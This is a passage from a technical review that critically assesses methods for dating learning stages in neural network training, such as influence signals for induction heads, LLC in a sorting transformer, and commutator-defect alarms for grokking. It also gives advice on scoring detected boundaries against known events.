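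To test this, Lee and colleagues measured influence in their retrained 14-million-parameter Pythia model, using sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. The model never trained on these sequences, and the weight sampling used only text. Different sequences had no tokens in common, so the repetition was the only structure they shared. During training, the correlation between losses on repeated tokens from different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off. Correlations involving unrepeated tokens stayed low. The induction scores of the heads that became induction heads started to rise just before the influence signal did.

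The comparison with unrepeated tokens is good evidence that the signal is related to induction, and checkpoints every 100 steps make the order of the two rises fairly reliable. But the result comes from one training run, and Lee and colleagues don't quantify the lag or define a rule for locating a boundary from the influence curve. They also chose repeated sequences because they already knew which circuit to look for, so the method as used here is not a stage detector.

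The detected date also depends on the test data. When the team measured influence on ordinary text, using public Pythia checkpoints, the signal for tokens in repeated pairs began to change at about step 128, well before Pythia's induction heads form, and strengthened for the next 30,000 steps. The signal may have started changing this early because the repeated pairs included common phrases, which a model can learn as global bigrams.

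In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to change when induction heads form. They trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting weights, giving tokens in repeated pairs four times their usual weight in the loss during a different 500-step window each time. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. They formed sooner, as early as step 5,000, when the window started at step 4,000 or 5,000, while the influence signal was changing rapidly. The earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. The influence signal can therefore indicate when the model will respond to more induction data, but this is different from dating a boundary.

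A simpler network matched a known hierarchy more clearly. Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to associate living things with their features. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The influence between examples peaked when their internal representations split. Retraining without one example changed the losses on the others in a similar pattern over time. The mathematics of this network is known exactly, so the agreement is strong evidence for the theory. But a linear network has no attention heads, so the result gives little indication of how well the method would date a transformer's circuits.

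### A sorting model that reorganises itself

Accuracy can stay flat while a model's internal structure changes. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model's input is the unsorted list, a separator and the part of the sorted list produced so far. To produce the next number, the model must attend to the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the current one and copy it.

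The model learned to sort within about a hundred steps, during which the LLC rose quickly. At first, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. The LLC then fell as each head specialised in its own ranges, while accuracy stayed flat. The split was weaker but still present in models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to simplify networks.

An accuracy curve would miss this change, but it was visible in the loss. When the heads specialised, the loss fell again on lists like those in the training data, but not on lists with more closely spaced numbers. A detector that uses the loss might therefore have found the same boundary.

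The experiment is also a weak test of the LLC's timing, because the LLC helped define the stages. Urdshals and Urdshals chose the boundaries by looking at the LLC, the loss, and the circuits' matrix ranks and heat maps. They note that a rule based only on the minima and maxima of the curves would not have produced the stage with overlapping heads.

The LLC also fell slightly in models with one head, which cannot divide the numbers between heads, so specialisation may not explain the whole fall in the two-head model. Results without layer normalisation, which keeps activations on a common scale, favour the LLC over matrix rank, a simpler measure of complexity. The ranks of the circuits' matrices fell considerably while the model was only 20% accurate, but the LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them.

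### Alarms far ahead of the event

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to testing a geometric detector on a grammar. Xu trained a two-layer transformer on only 50 strings of brackets to report the nesting depth at each position. A running count solves this task, so there is one rule to learn and no hierarchy of latent symbols whose learning could be dated. The known event is grokking, which Xu dates to the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 98% accuracy on new strings.

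The alarm comes from a measure called the commutator defect. Starting from the same weights, the program takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and compares the result with taking the steps in the opposite order:

$$\mathcal{D}=\frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}.$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the final weights for the two orders, η is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order makes no difference, so the defect is zero. Xu dates the alarm to the first step at which the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

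The alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs for which Xu lists both dates, but with a tolerance of 0.1 in log10, only one alarm would count as a hit. Grokking came at 1.2 to 44 times the alarm step, with a median of about 13. With a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came at step 200 for all three seeds, but grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm did not help predict which of these runs would generalise first.

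Xu also reports that the lead time grows as the grokking time to the power 1.13, and takes an exponent above 1 to mean that warnings come proportionally earlier in slower runs. An alarm unrelated to grokking could give a similar exponent. If it always came at step 200, the lead would be 800 steps for a run that groks at step 1,000 and 9,800 for one that groks at step 10,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.09. It matters more whether the alarm also goes off in runs that never grok. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30 to 50 times in such runs, easily enough to meet the tenfold condition.

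Interventions give better evidence that the defect is connected to learning. Pushing the weights once in the direction of the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and removing the part of each update outside the main learning directions delayed it to about step 4,500. These experiments support the idea that movement in such directions helps the model generalise, but they do not make the alarm's timing more precise.

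One run, with a learning rate of 0.01, shows how much the score can depend on the definition of the event. The alarm came at step 900, when accuracy first passed 98%. Accuracy then kept falling back and did not stay above 98% for three evaluations until step 11,900. The alarm was therefore 11,000 steps early if the event is defined as this sustained accuracy rather than the first crossing.

Turning points in the path of the weights were also inconsistent across tasks. In one run on a bracket task, the share of movement along the main direction peaked at step 600, before grokking at step 2,900. In a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, that share kept rising through grokking.

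Billa's most successful measure has the same weakness as Xu's alarm. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their total, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals 2 when two directions are equally strong and the rest are empty. In all eight tasks and all six model sizes, RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa counts its minimum as a precursor if it comes before the model acquires the task. It did so every time for addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which typically took thousands of steps to learn. But any event in the first few hundred steps would have had the same perfect record. RankMe's minimum value also did not predict which of these hard tasks the model would learn first.

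Billa measured the LLC only on the smallest model, where it peaked at about step 400 and then declined without a distinct event before each acquisition. This is only weak evidence against the LLC, because the model was learning eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and a single curve for the whole model may not separate so many overlapping changes. Billa also did not apply Hoogland and colleagues' plateau rule, so there are no LLC boundaries to score.

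### Where simple counting goes wrong

Two skills can improve in a single drop in the loss, as in sparse grammars, but the halfway definition still gives two dates. If the dates are close together, one detected boundary can be within the tolerance of both but can match only one, so the other counts as a miss. The experimenter should merge such dates into one event before scoring a detector that uses the loss. To measure how well a detector separates skills, the experimenter can increase the vocabulary size $V$ of a dense grammar until the detector starts to report two boundaries. In dense grammars, the ratio of the second learning time to the first grows roughly as $V^2$, so doubling $V$ moves the two dates about 0.6 further apart in log10.

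Changes can also cancel out in the average loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that, along one direction in their Wikipedia model's weight space, the loss on appositives (as in "my brother, a doctor") moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. To separate such groups, a method needs a score for each group.

Some changes in a circuit barely affect the loss. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained their sorting model on more closely spaced numbers, one head gradually stopped handling its share of the numbers and began to suppress what the other head was copying. This stage began when the LLC reached its minimum. Disabling the suppressing head at the end of training left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly. A loss-based detector could miss such an event, so it is fairer to score changes in circuits separately from changes in predictions.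 Where several circuits compete to perform a function, the event to detect should be the function's appearance in any layer.

Widely spaced checkpoints can only place a known date within an interval. If an experimenter saves the model every 1,000 steps and first sees an induction head at step 2,000, the head could have formed at any time after step 1,000, so its date is uncertain by 0.30 in log10. At step 20,000, the same spacing leaves an uncertainty of only 0.02. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* used checkpoints 10 million tokens apart up to 100 million tokens and 100 million apart after that, so an onset just after the change in spacing is also uncertain by 0.30. If the interval extends beyond the tolerance, the experimenter may be unable to tell whether a boundary is a hit or a miss, and should then count it as neither. Checkpoints evenly spaced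 in log time avoid most of this problem. Saving the model each time the step count grows by 12% keeps the uncertainty at 0.05 and takes only about 60 checkpoints between steps 100 and 100,000.

A boundary that counts as a false alarm may mark real structure that the experimenter did not anticipate. This can happen even when the data come from exact rules, as they do for the linear-regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues. An experimenter could list two events in advance. The model should learn to predict zero, which is the best prediction without context in this task, and it should learn to infer each sequence's function from its examples. The model's predictions came closest to zero slightly after the LLC boundary at step 1,000, and its in-context learning improved between that boundary and the one at step 40,000. The boundaries at steps 126,000 and 320,000 would count as false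 alarms.

The model still changed during this period. From step 40,000, many weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero, and after step 126,000 this collapse spread to earlier layers. The model also became worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs, although it kept improving on typical ones. An experimenter who knows the rules that generate the data can work out what a model can learn from the data, but not every way the network may reorganise itself.

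Such a discovery should not change the original score, because the event was not on the list. The experimenter can add the event to the list for new training runs and check whether the boundary appears at the predicted time. Repeating the run with other seeds is not enough, because the same smoothing or sampling settings could produce the same false boundary every time. In the regression model, a stronger test is to hold the normalisation weights fixed during training and see whether the late boundaries disappear.
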